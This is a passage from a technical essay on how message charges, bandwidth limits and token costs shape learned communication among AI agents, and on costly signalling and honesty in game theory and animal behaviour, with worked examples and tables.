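The same limit applies when one state is rarer, as long as the sender speaks only in that state. If state A comes up 10% of the time, speaking only then costs 0.1c per round on average and prevents a mistake in 10% of rounds.

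Before a code exists, the charge weighs much more heavily than the benefit. As in the analysis of learning without charges, let p and q be the chances that the sender sends m1 in states A and B, and r and s the chances that the receiver picks act A after m1 and after silence. The average payoff is

½ + ½(p − q)(r − s) − ½c(p + q)

The benefit of talking is half the product of two differences, both close to zero at first. If each is 0.02, the benefit is 0.0002. The charge doesn't depend on these differences, so at c = 0.1 a sender that speaks half the time loses 0.05, which is 250 times the benefit.

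Speaking in state A raises the chance of the right act from s to r, so the sender gains from speaking only if r − s is greater than the charge c. If the receiver barely responds to messages, the sender does best to say nothing in either state.

Suppose the agents learn by gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1, starting from p = 0.51, q = 0.49 and a receiver that ignores messages. Without a charge, they reach a nearly perfect code in 48 steps. With c = 0.5, the charge pushes p and q down by 0.025 at every step, and the sender is silent by step 22. At that point r − s is only 0.07, and it would have to exceed 0.5 for sending a message to be worth the charge. The receiver cannot learn to respond to messages it never gets, so the pair earns 0.5 from then on, although it would earn 0.75 with a code.

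The average payoff doubles, from 0.25 to 0.5, while the number of messages falls to zero. An engineer who saw only the training curves might take this for progress.

A code forms only if the differences grow quickly enough, before the sender stops sending messages. When the sender's initial tendency is weaker, a code takes longer to form and a smaller charge is enough to prevent it.

| Starting value of p − q | Charge above which the pair falls silent |
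|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 0.32 |
| 0.002 | about 0.20 |
| 0.0002 | about 0.14 |

A sender that starts out silent is worse off still, because any charge above r − s keeps it silent.

Once a code exists, r − s is 1, so the sender keeps sending messages at any charge below 1. A charge of 0.5 therefore stops untrained agents from sending messages but not a trained pair, so its effect depends on when it begins.

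An information limit, by contrast, slows learning in this game but never makes babbling stable. When the sender uses m1 half the time overall, a small difference d between p and q carries about d²/2 nats of information, so the charge, βd²/2, is of the same order as the benefit. At β = 1, a small joint deviation grows by about 4% per step instead of 10%. The limit also makes the final code less reliable, because the sender saves information by sometimes sending the wrong message. It sends the right message 98% of the time at β = 0.25, 88% at β = 0.5 and 73% at β = 1.

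In practice, strong information limits do hurt performance. Wang and colleagues found that an intermediate limit worked best in a game where agents spread out to cover landmarks. A stricter limit removed information the agents needed, and a looser one let through redundant information that slowed learning. In battles in the video game StarCraft II, agents with the limit at first performed no better than agents that communicated freely, but later overtook them.

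### When signalling means taking a worse action

Sending a message can reduce the sender's reward even without a penalty term if the sender can communicate only through its actions. Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022) study senders of this kind in *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes*. In their example, the sender learns which of two equally likely facts is true, then chooses among three actions that earn 4, 3 and 0. The receiver sees the action and guesses the fact, and a correct guess earns the pair another ζ.

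If the sender always takes the best action, the receiver has to guess, and the pair averages 4 + ζ/2. If the sender takes the best action for one fact and the second-best for the other, the receiver is always right, and the pair averages 3.5 + ζ. Signalling through actions in this way is better only when ζ is above 1.

| Value of a right guess, ζ | Always the best action | Signal with the second-best action |
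|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.25 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 13.5 |

The worse action costs 1 in half the rounds, so this is the two-state game with c = 1 and a match worth ζ.

Ordinary learners can fail to find the code even at ζ = 10. The sender quickly learns that the first action earns the most, because that reward does not depend on the receiver. Once the sender always takes that action, the pair is in a babbling equilibrium and earns 4.5 less per round than it would with the code.

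Sokota and colleagues avoid the search. They first train a policy on the task alone, with a bonus for random choices, and give this policy to both agents. An algorithm then matches facts to actions so that the sender's choice reveals as much as possible about the fact, while the sender still takes each action as often as the policy would.

With a bonus weight of 1, the policy in the example takes the three actions 72%, 27% and 1% of the time. The sender can always take the best action for the first fact and, for the second, take it 44% of the time and one of the others the rest of the time. The receiver then guesses right 78% of the time, and at ζ = 10 the pair averages about 11.5. This is less than the pair would earn with the perfect code, but neither agent had to discover anything about the other.

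The method also works on a much larger scale. Sokota and colleagues encoded black-and-white images in an agent's moves in the video game Pong. The images came through without errors, and the agent still scored at or near the maximum. This worked because many moves in Pong are about equally good, so choosing among them barely affects the score.

### Charging from the start, or later

In *Over-communicate no more*, Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues (2022) tested how the form and timing of a charge for messages affect learning. The sender sees a whole maze. The receiver walks through the maze and sees either nothing or only the three squares ahead. At each step the sender picks one of five symbols, one of which means nothing and is always free. Both agents earn 1 if the receiver reaches the target within 100 steps. When all symbols were free, pairs in the main maze learned to solve the task,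 and the sender sent a message at every step.

The researchers then charged the sender 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 for each use of the other four symbols. Senders sent few messages early in training, and very few pairs learned to solve the task reliably. Each charge was small compared with the reward of 1, but an untrained sender incurs it many times. A sender that picks symbols at random uses a charged one about 80 times in a 100-step episode. At 0.05 each, the charges total 4, which is four times the most it could earn.

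Kalinowska and colleagues let pairs of agents send symbols for free at first, then raised the charge in stages as each pair succeeded. These pairs learned as reliably as pairs that were never charged, but they sent only slightly fewer messages, and the rising charge hardly changed a code once it worked.

The two-state game explains why the code survived, but not why the sender kept sending needless messages. This is likely because the sender and receiver must change together to drop a message, just as they must to start a code. If the sender goes quiet in a corridor where it used to send "straight on", a receiver that has never gone without a message there may turn the wrong way.

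In a third version, messages were free, but the receiver had to give up a move to request a message. Pairs succeeded about as often as those with free messages and talked far less. A receiver that could see a little and had no memory asked 2.06 times per episode on average, against an optimum of 2 (one question at each junction). A receiver that could see nothing asked 9.76 times, against an optimum of 9.

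Kalinowska and colleagues conclude that charging agents time works better than deducting reward for messages, but their comparison changed more than the kind of charge. The charge moved from the sender to the receiver, so the sender could keep trying out symbols without penalty. It was also small, since waiting one step reduced the value of the final reward by only 1%. Deducting 0.01 for each of the receiver's questions would have shown whether lost time itself made the difference.

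Chaabouni and colleagues also charged from the start, adding 0.5 to the loss for each symbol. Average message length fell from 29.4 to 7.2, and the most common items had the shortest messages. But the agents learned more slowly and fewer runs succeeded, and successes fell further as the penalty rose. At the highest penalties, in a version with 1,000 symbols, the researchers could not train the agents to communicate at all.

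### Letting the code form first

ECNet, a system by Vijay and colleagues, subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each message. In early trials, agents often shut down their channels before they had learned to write useful messages. So the researchers charged for messages in only half the training episodes, and told the agents in each episode whether the charge applied.

This fits the two-state game. In the free episodes, the agents can develop a code just as they would with no charge. The receiver uses the same network in both kinds of episode, so it also responds to messages in the charged ones. There, r − s is already greater than c, so the sender gets a higher net reward by speaking than by staying silent.

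In a hunting game, ten agents search a grid for one stationary target and succeed if they all stand on it at once. Without a charge, each agent sent 711 messages per episode, and the best network design succeeded 81% of the time. With a charge of 0.001 per message, the same design succeeded 83% of the time and each agent sent 182 messages, about 75% fewer. Agents with no channel succeeded 14% of the time.

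In their work on teams that include people, Karten and colleagues used three stages. In the first, every agent had to send a message at every step. In the second, agents could choose whether to send, but they earned a reward for sending so that they would not stop as soon as they had the option. The budget applied only in the third stage. The task was a traffic junction where up to ten cars could not see each other and had to avoid collisions.

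| Messages allowed | Easy junction: messages sent | Easy junction: success | Medium junction: messages sent | Medium junction: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% | 95.9% |
| 90% | 88.9% | 98.3% | 88.3% | 95.5% |
| 50% | 58.8% | 98.0% | 44.5% | 94.7% |
| 30% | 28.2% | 98.3% | 26.1% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 19.5% | 95.9% | – | – |

Cutting about three-quarters of the messages at the medium junction lowered the success rate by 2.8 percentage points. Learning in stages was also faster. On the easy junction, agents that always sent messages learned the task in 199 rounds of training, and the budget stage took 35 more. Agents that learned what to send and whether to send at the same time needed 1,262 rounds.

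Karten and colleagues found that when people took the place of one of the cars, a moderate reduction in communication lowered their mental effort and gave the best team results. Limiting messages can therefore help people as well as save bandwidth, since a person can miss an important warning among many irrelevant ones.

Karten and colleagues' paper on lossless communication goes further by cutting messages only after the agents have learned to communicate. The researchers trained agents with an open channel and the extra task of reconstructing, from the messages, what all the agents could see. They then identified the messages that made no difference to the reward and blocked them, with no further reinforcement learning. Depending on the game, agents could drop between about a fifth and three-quarters of their messages with no loss of reward.

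Training included a message penalty only when the budget was tighter than that. Success then fell as the budget shrank, but agents that first learned to communicate needed about half as much total training as agents that learned everything at once.

### Narrow links and token bills

Some recent work limits the channel itself instead of charging agents for messages. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026) combines an information limit with vector quantization, which replaces each message with the nearest entry in a short learned list, so the agent sends only the entry's number. The agents succeeded in 38.75% of attempts, compared with 13.75% for agents without a channel. The compressed messages were therefore useful, but this comparison does not measure how much performance was lost to compression.

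*Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2026) compressed messages of ten numbers to between 80% and 20% of their length, and the receiver reconstructed them with some error. Performance fell as compression increased, but the agents still learned the tasks. Training rewards messages that help predict what an agent will observe next, which keeps them informative while the channel limits their size. There is no penalty for sending messages, so an agent saves nothing by staying silent, and the training avoids the trap in the two-state game.

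In teams of language models, the scarce resource is usually the token, the piece of a word that a model reads or writes at a time. Providers commonly charge per token, and although an agent writes a message only once, every recipient has to read it. If five agents each write a 200-token message in each of ten rounds, and each rereads the whole conversation after every round, together they write 10,000 tokens and read 275,000. Storing already processed text can make rereading much cheaper, but the conversation still takes up room that each model could use for its own work.

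These agents share a language, so they can already understand one another, like a trained pair in the two-state game, and a moderate charge does not prevent that. The charge can still make some messages not worth sending. For example, the messages between CooperBench's coding agents did not help them complete more tasks, so by that measure they were not worth the tokens.

The operator pays for an agent's tokens. Unless the designer makes token use part of the reward or the instructions, the agent has no more reason to be brief than Chaabouni and colleagues' sender had when longer messages carried no penalty. Reading a teammate's post does take time away from the agent's own task, though. This may be part of why the Fable 5.1 agents never opened one another's posts, although nobody has tested that explanation.

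### Whether a low message count hides a failure

Critics can object that a charge makes a failure to communicate look like efficiency. Agents that never learned to communicate send very few messages, so a report that leads with the number of messages saved will make these agents seem successful.

In one Secret game experiment, the agents used TarMAC, a network that weighs incoming messages by relevance. A message charge of 0.01 reduced the number of messages sent by the agent that knew the secret from 76 per episode to 1.79. Telling all four teammates takes four messages, so in many episodes the secret cannot have reached everyone. The teammates earned 4.58 out of 20, compared with 18.35 when messages were free.

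Vijay and colleagues report a starker case with three agents, each holding a secret for one partner. In one set-up nobody sent messages, yet the partners averaged 11.97 out of 20, with a standard deviation of 8.24. A partner that always knew the secret would earn 20, and one that guessed among the five actions would earn 4. An even mix of these two scores has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 8. The researchers trained on equal numbers of free and charged episodes, so the figure may combine perfect scores in the free ones with guessing in the charged ones. If so, the charge ended communication completely, though the average doesn't show it.

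The choice of which runs to count can also make results look better. Chaabouni and colleagues calculated average lengths from successful runs only, so the fall in average length from 29.4 to 7.2 leaves out the additional runs that failed because of the charge. The 75% saving in the hunting game comes from the best of three network designs at the same charge.

| Network design | Success without charge | Success with charge | Messages per agent with charge |
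|---|---|---|---|
| TarMAC | 81% | 83% | 182 |
| CommNet, which averages incoming messages | 79% | 50% | 89 |
| TarMAC-Sigmoid, which weighs each message separately | 66% | 47% | 188 |

A designer who can try several networks and keep the best one may well get the saving without losing reward. The table does not support the broader claim that a charge removes only waste. Karten and colleagues similarly complain that in many cases where the field claims savings without loss, reward has in fact dropped.

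The objection applies more to the reporting than to the charge. Vijay and colleagues printed the receivers' scores next to the message counts, so readers can see the failures. Readers need comparisons, over all the runs, with agents that talk freely and with agents that cannot talk. Without the second comparison, a designer could charge the two humanoids that carried a box together for messages, cut all their messages, and report a 100% saving with almost no loss, although those robots never needed a channel. Wittner found no standard way of reporting such costs in the literature, which makes savings from different papers hard to compare.

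Another check is to drop messages at random. Vijay and colleagues did this in a game where each of two agents knows the other's destination but not its own, and the destinations sometimes move.

| How agents decide when to send | Share of messages sent | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 14.8 |
| ETC-Net, an earlier method that learns when to send | 46% | 16.5 |
| At random | 50% | 18.7 |
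| ECNet, price 0.2 | 29% | 16.4 |
| At random | 30% | 22.2 |
| ECNet, price 0.4 | 16% | 17.9 |
| At random | 15% | 29.4 |

At about half the usual traffic, dropping messages at random did only slightly worse than ETC-Net, so most of ETC-Net's reduction in traffic required no skill in choosing when to send messages. At 15% of the usual traffic, agents that dropped messages at random took about 65% longer than agents trained with a charge, so the charged agents had learned which messages mattered. The charged agents were still about a fifth slower than agents that always sent messages.

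## Costs that make a message credible

The hunting and traffic agents that were penalized for sending messages shared a reward, so receivers had no reason to doubt the messages, and the penalty only had to reduce communication. When the sender may want to mislead, a cost can also give the receiver a reason to believe the message. A message penalty is the same whatever the sender knows, but a costly signal has a net cost or benefit that differs between kinds of sender, so sending it reveals which kind the sender is. Because both are called costs, it is easy to assume that a penalty will also keep agents honest.

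### When a flat charge separates senders

Suppose the receiver in the two-state game still wants its act to match the state, but the sender wants act A in both states. Free messages then fail, as they did when Sally wanted the demanding job regardless of her ability. Call the sender a good type in state A and a bad type in state B.

Suppose m1 costs 6 and m2 costs nothing, and act A is worth 10 to the good type and 4 to the bad type. If the receiver answers m1 with act A and m2 with act B, the good type gains 10 − 6 = 4 by sending m1, while the bad type would lose 6 − 4 = 2. Only the good type sends m1, so the receiver is right to believe it. Any cost between 4 and 10 has the same effect.

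If act A is worth 10 to both types, no flat charge for sending m1 separates them. Both send m1 if the charge is below 10, and neither does if it is above 10. At exactly 10 both are indifferent, so neither has a reason to act differently from the other. The cost has to differ between the types, for example 2 for the good type and 12 for the bad type.

| Value of act A (good, bad) | Cost of m1 (good, bad) | Net gain from m1 (good, bad) | Who sends m1 |
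|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 4 | 6, 6 | 4, −2 | Good type only |
| 10, 10 | 6, 6 | 4, 4 | Both |
| 10, 10 | 12, 12 | −2, −2 | Neither |
| 10, 10 | 2, 12 | 8, −2 | Good type only |
| 4, 10 | 6, 6 | −2, 4 | Bad type only |

In the last row, the charge deters only the honest sender from sending m1. A receiver that noticed this would answer m1 with act B, and then nobody would send m1. This can happen when a swindler stands to gain more from a victim's trust than an honest trader would.

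### Education as a signal

Economists usually trace the idea to Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer cannot see how productive an applicant is but can see the applicant's education. In Spence's example, Group I workers are worth 1 to the employer and Group II workers are worth 2, regardless of education. Reaching education level y costs a Group I worker y and a Group II worker y/2, counting time and effort as well as money.

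Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with education of at least y* and 1 to everyone else. Nobody gains by getting more than y*, or by getting some education but less than y*, so each worker chooses between 0 and y*.

1. Group I stays at 0 if 1 > 2 − y*, which means y* must be above 1.
2. Group II chooses y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* must be below 2.

When y* is between 1 and 2, the employer's beliefs are correct. If education cost both groups y, the two conditions could not both hold. Spence calls it a critical assumption that signalling costs fall as productivity rises.

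Later economists call the general version the single-crossing condition. It requires that, for any increase in the signal, the same type always needs less extra reward to make the increase worthwhile. Here Group II needs half a unit of pay for each extra unit of education, while Group I needs a whole unit. On a graph of pay against education, a line joining the combinations that a worker likes equally well is therefore steeper for Group I, so a line for one group crosses a line for the other only once.

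A signal can be fully informative and still harm everybody who might use it. If half the workers are in each group and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With y* = 1.5, Group I gets 1 and Group II gets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. Any y* between 1 and 2 gives an equilibrium, and in this example Group II is worse off in every one of them than it would be without signalling.

### How small the cost can be

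*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) applies this reasoning to distrust between two groups. Each group is either normal or bad, and outsiders cannot tell which. When members of the two groups meet, each chooses peace or conflict. A normal player earns 1 if both choose peace, 0 if both choose conflict, something in between for attacking a peaceful opponent, and a negative payoff for being attacked while peaceful. Bad players always choose conflict. Before they act, one player can send the other a private message.

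Gyarmathy and Lukyanov prove that if messages are free, every equilibrium is babbling, because all senders, including bad ones, want the receiver to choose peace.

They then make the conciliatory message slightly costly. It costs least for normal senders whose past experience of the other group was reassuring, more for normal senders whose experience was alarming, and at least that much for bad senders. They state that however small these costs are, there is an equilibrium in which only the reassured senders use the message and the receiver sometimes answers with peace. The receiver answers with peace less often when the costs are smaller.

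The proof has a gap. In the proof, peace remains unlikely, so the sender chooses conflict after sending the conciliatory message. A receiver that expected this would lose by choosing peace, so it would never make the choice the proof requires.

The idea does work in a game where the receiver's best act depends only on the state. Suppose state A comes up 30% of the time in the two-state game, and act A is worth 10 to the good type and 4 to the bad type. Sending m1 costs 2, which is too little to deter the bad type. The following is then an equilibrium.

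1. The good type always sends m1, and the bad type sends it three times in seven. Each type then accounts for 30% of all rounds with an m1.
2. A receiver that hears m1 therefore thinks the two states equally likely, and it picks act A half the time. After m2 it knows the state is B.
3. The bad type gets 4 half the time from m1, which is exactly the charge, so it is content to mix. The good type gets 5 on average and pays 2.

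The message carries 0.28 of the 0.88 bits needed to identify the state. If the charge falls to 0.2, the sender behaves as before, but the receiver picks act A after m1 only 5% of the time. The message therefore carries some information at any positive charge. But the receiver is right in 70% of rounds, the same as if it ignored the messages and always picked act B, and the whole gain goes to the good type.

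### Burning money

A sender can also incur a cost by publicly destroying something of value. *Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 2000) adds this option to Crawford and Sobel's game, where the sender has a bias b. Burning a given sum costs the sender the same in every state, so it can inform the receiver only if senders in different states value the receiver's response differently.

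Senders in higher states gain more from a higher action. With a bias of b = 0.05, raising the action from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth 0.08 to a sender in state 0.9 but only 0.02 to one in state 0.6. A charge of 0.05 for the higher action would separate them, because only the first would gain by paying it, just as the flat charge of 6 separated the two types.

A sender who can burn enough money can reveal every state exactly, even when the bias is too large for any free message to be informative. Claiming a slightly higher state gains the sender 2b per unit of exaggeration, so the amount burned must rise at the same rate, and a sender in state t burns 2bt. The sender's average loss is then b² + b, compared with b² + 1/12 from babbling, so the sender does better with full revelation only when b is below 1/12.

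| Bias b | Sender's loss, babbling | Sender's loss, best free code | Sender's loss, full revelation by burning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.086 | 0.018 | 0.053 |
| 0.25 | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.313 |

The receiver's loss under full revelation is 0, so it gets all the benefit and the sender pays for it.

*A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) corrects an error in the main theorem of Austen-Smith and Banks. Full revelation is still possible under the corrected version. The paper also proves that, apart from knife-edge cases, burning money does not let free messages influence the receiver where they could not before. When the bias is 0.25 or more, two senders who burn the same amount cannot get different responses by saying different things. If the sender can burn only a small amount, the possible equilibria are close to those with free messages alone.

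In *Money talks?* (2011), de Haan, Offerman and Sloof let human senders both send free messages and burn money. Senders mostly relied on the free messages, which, as in Cai and Wang's experiment, carried more information than the best free-message equilibrium allows. As the conflict of interest grew, senders in high states began to burn money to back up exaggerated claims. They burned much less than the theory requires for full separation, but receivers still gave their claims more weight.

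### Costs that fall on lies

Kartik's 2009 model, in which lying itself is costly, fitted those results best. If messages and states both run from 0 to 10, a sender in state t that reports m bears a cost of k × (m − t)², where k measures its dislike of lying. Reporting 10 therefore costs 0 in state 10, 4k in state 8 and 100k in state 0. As in the case of 2 against 12, the same message costs more for the sender it misdescribes.

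In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) studies an equilibrium in which senders in low states exaggerate moderately, each by a different amount, so the receiver can work out the true state. Senders in the highest states all say "10" because they have no room left to exaggerate. According to Kartik, the outcome approaches that of free talk as the cost of misreporting shrinks.

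Lying can only have a cost if messages have an agreed meaning, because otherwise nothing counts as a lie. Such a cost therefore could not have helped the agents that started with meaningless symbols to build a code.

The receiver can also impose the cost by checking claims. *Lies and consequences* shows that, in a game where interests partly overlap, even a small chance of detecting a false claim makes full revelation possible. When the sender wants act A in every state, detection must come with a fine to deter lying. Suppose act A is worth 10 to the bad type and the receiver catches one lie in ten. A lie then earns 10 nine times out of ten, so the fine has to exceed 90 to deter it.

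### Handicaps in animals

Biologists developed the idea of costly signals separately. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle to explain why peacocks grow tails that endanger them. He argued that the tail is reliable evidence of quality because it is a burden. He later extended the principle to all animal signals, arguing that their wastefulness keeps them reliable.

Many biologists doubted that costs could keep signals honest until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990. In the model, each male chooses how strongly to signal, and a stronger signal reduces a low-quality male's fitness more than a high-quality male's. This is Spence's condition with fitness in place of money. High-quality males therefore signal more strongly, and females can infer quality from the signal.

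John Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game (1991) is a smaller example. Sidney, wounded in battle, is said to have given his water to a comrade in greater need. In the game, a donor holds a resource that guarantees the survival of whoever uses it. Giving it away lowers the donor's fitness by *d*. The other player, the signaller, loses *a* in fitness without the resource if it is needy and *b* if it is healthy, where *a* is larger. Only the signaller knows whether it is needy, and it can ask for the resource at a cost *c*. The players are relatives, so each one's payoff is its own fitness plus a fraction *k* of the other's.

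Getting the resource is worth a − kd to a needy signaller and b − kd to a healthy one, because each also counts its relative's loss d, weighted by their shared interest k. An honest request therefore needs a cost between these two values, as with the charge between 4 and 10. Bergstrom and Lachmann point out in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?* that the lowest believable cost is b − kd. This cost falls as k grows. When b is less than kd, a healthy signaller would rather its relative kept the resource, and honest requests can be free.

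### When honesty costs more than it is worth

Bergstrom and Lachmann's main result is that honest signalling can leave both players worse off than silence. When a = 0.8, b = 0.5, d = 0.3, k = 0.5 and half of signallers are needy, the lowest cost that makes a request believable is 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. If nobody signals, the donor does best by always giving the resource away.

| Equilibrium | Signaller's fitness, counting the relative | Donor's fitness, counting the relative |
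|---|---|---|
| Honest requests at cost 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| No requests, donor always gives | 1.35 | 1.20 |

In a version of the game where both players' needs are spread evenly over a continuous range, honest signalling leaves both worse off than no signalling whenever their relatedness, k, is below about 0.82. This includes full siblings, whose k is 0.5.

This makes it hard to explain how such signals evolved, since a population would have to move from a better state to a worse one. Quanta Magazine (2013) describes an answer by Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger, who modelled signals that are only partly honest. Low-quality animals sometimes send the high-quality signal, and receivers sometimes respond to it. These outcomes are stable whether signal costs are high or low, and simulated populations can reach them. The equilibrium with a charge of 2 in the two-state game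 is also partly honest.

In *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, Kane and Zollman (2015) simulated evolution in the Sir Philip Sidney game, under conditions where populations could evolve either fully honest, costly signals or partly honest ones. Populations were far more likely to evolve the partly honest signals. Fully honest, costly signaling can therefore be stable but unlikely to evolve.

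### The cost of deviating

Another challenge is that a signal can be credible even if it costs the good type nothing. In the example with costs of 2 and 12, the bad type stays silent because m1 would cost it 12, so the signal would work as well if the good type's cost were zero instead of 2.

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, prove a general result that costs for exaggeration can keep signals honest even when honest signals cost little or nothing. In their simplest case, an animal can advertise any quality up to its true one for free but dies if it claims more, so every animal signals truthfully and none incurs a cost. They also construct less drastic cost functions that rise steeply just above the honest signal and keep honest signals almost free.

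Their contrast between peacocks and sparrows shows when this can happen. A male sparrow's black bib takes few resources to grow and advertises fighting ability. Other sparrows can test the claim by starting a fight, and they attack birds that exaggerate. A peahen cannot check a male's genes before mating or punish a deceiver afterwards, so the tail itself has to be costly to grow. Punishment by receivers can also misfire, because sparrows that misread an honest bib will start needless fights.

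Field evidence on these costs is hard to interpret. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* found no harm to chicks from begging at rates higher than those in 83% of earlier studies. This is evidence against honest begging being costly, but deceptive begging could still be costly. That is hard to measure because well-fed chicks do not beg voluntarily.

Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that biologists should abandon Zahavi's idea and that Grafen's model never supported it. Each male in the model invests as much in signalling as is worthwhile given its condition, rather than wasting resources to prove its quality, and selection favours efficient signalling. The cost that honest signallers incur is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than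 costs*, add that this cost can be negative, so that honest signallers benefit from the signal itself.

Penn and Számadó are right that honest signals need not be wasteful, but Spence's condition still holds. Honest senders have to pay only when a message costs them the same as it costs liars. In the first example, the good type paid 6 because both types faced the same charge.

### Testing a charge for honesty

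A cost can make a message credible if its size, relative to what the sender stands to gain, depends on the sender's information. The table applies this test to the common engineering charges and to a fine for lying, for a sender that wants the same act in every state.

| Charge | Does its weight depend on what the sender knows? | Effect on honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Price per message | Only if some senders gain more from being believed | Helps if honest senders gain more and the price lies between the two gains |
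| Message budget | Same as above | Same as above, but the designer need not know the gains |
| Price on length | Same as above, but the sender chooses how much to pay | Can work like burned money |
| Limit on information | Yes, in the wrong direction | Charges a truthful sender and exempts one that always sends m1 |
| Lost turn | Only if a turn is worth more to some senders | Helps if honest senders lose less by it |
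| Fine for a proven lie | Yes | Helps if the fine times the chance of detection exceeds the liar's remaining gain |

A limit on how often the sender can use a message can make it credible without anyone having to set the right message cost. Suppose message m1 leads to act A, which is worth 10 to the sender in state A and 4 in the other state. If the sender may use m1 only as often as state A occurs, it does best to save m1 for state A. A looser limit lets it also send m1 falsely in the other state.

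A penalty that is the same for every spoken message affects only the choice between speaking and staying silent. If m1 and m2 are both spoken, a false statement incurs the same penalty as a true one. If silence is one of the signals, the penalty can deter liars while honest senders still speak, but only if liars gain less from being believed than honest senders do.

Designers who want to save bandwidth tend to set message costs too low to screen out liars. The hunting agents faced a penalty of 0.001 per message, which would deter only a liar who expected to gain less than that from the lie.
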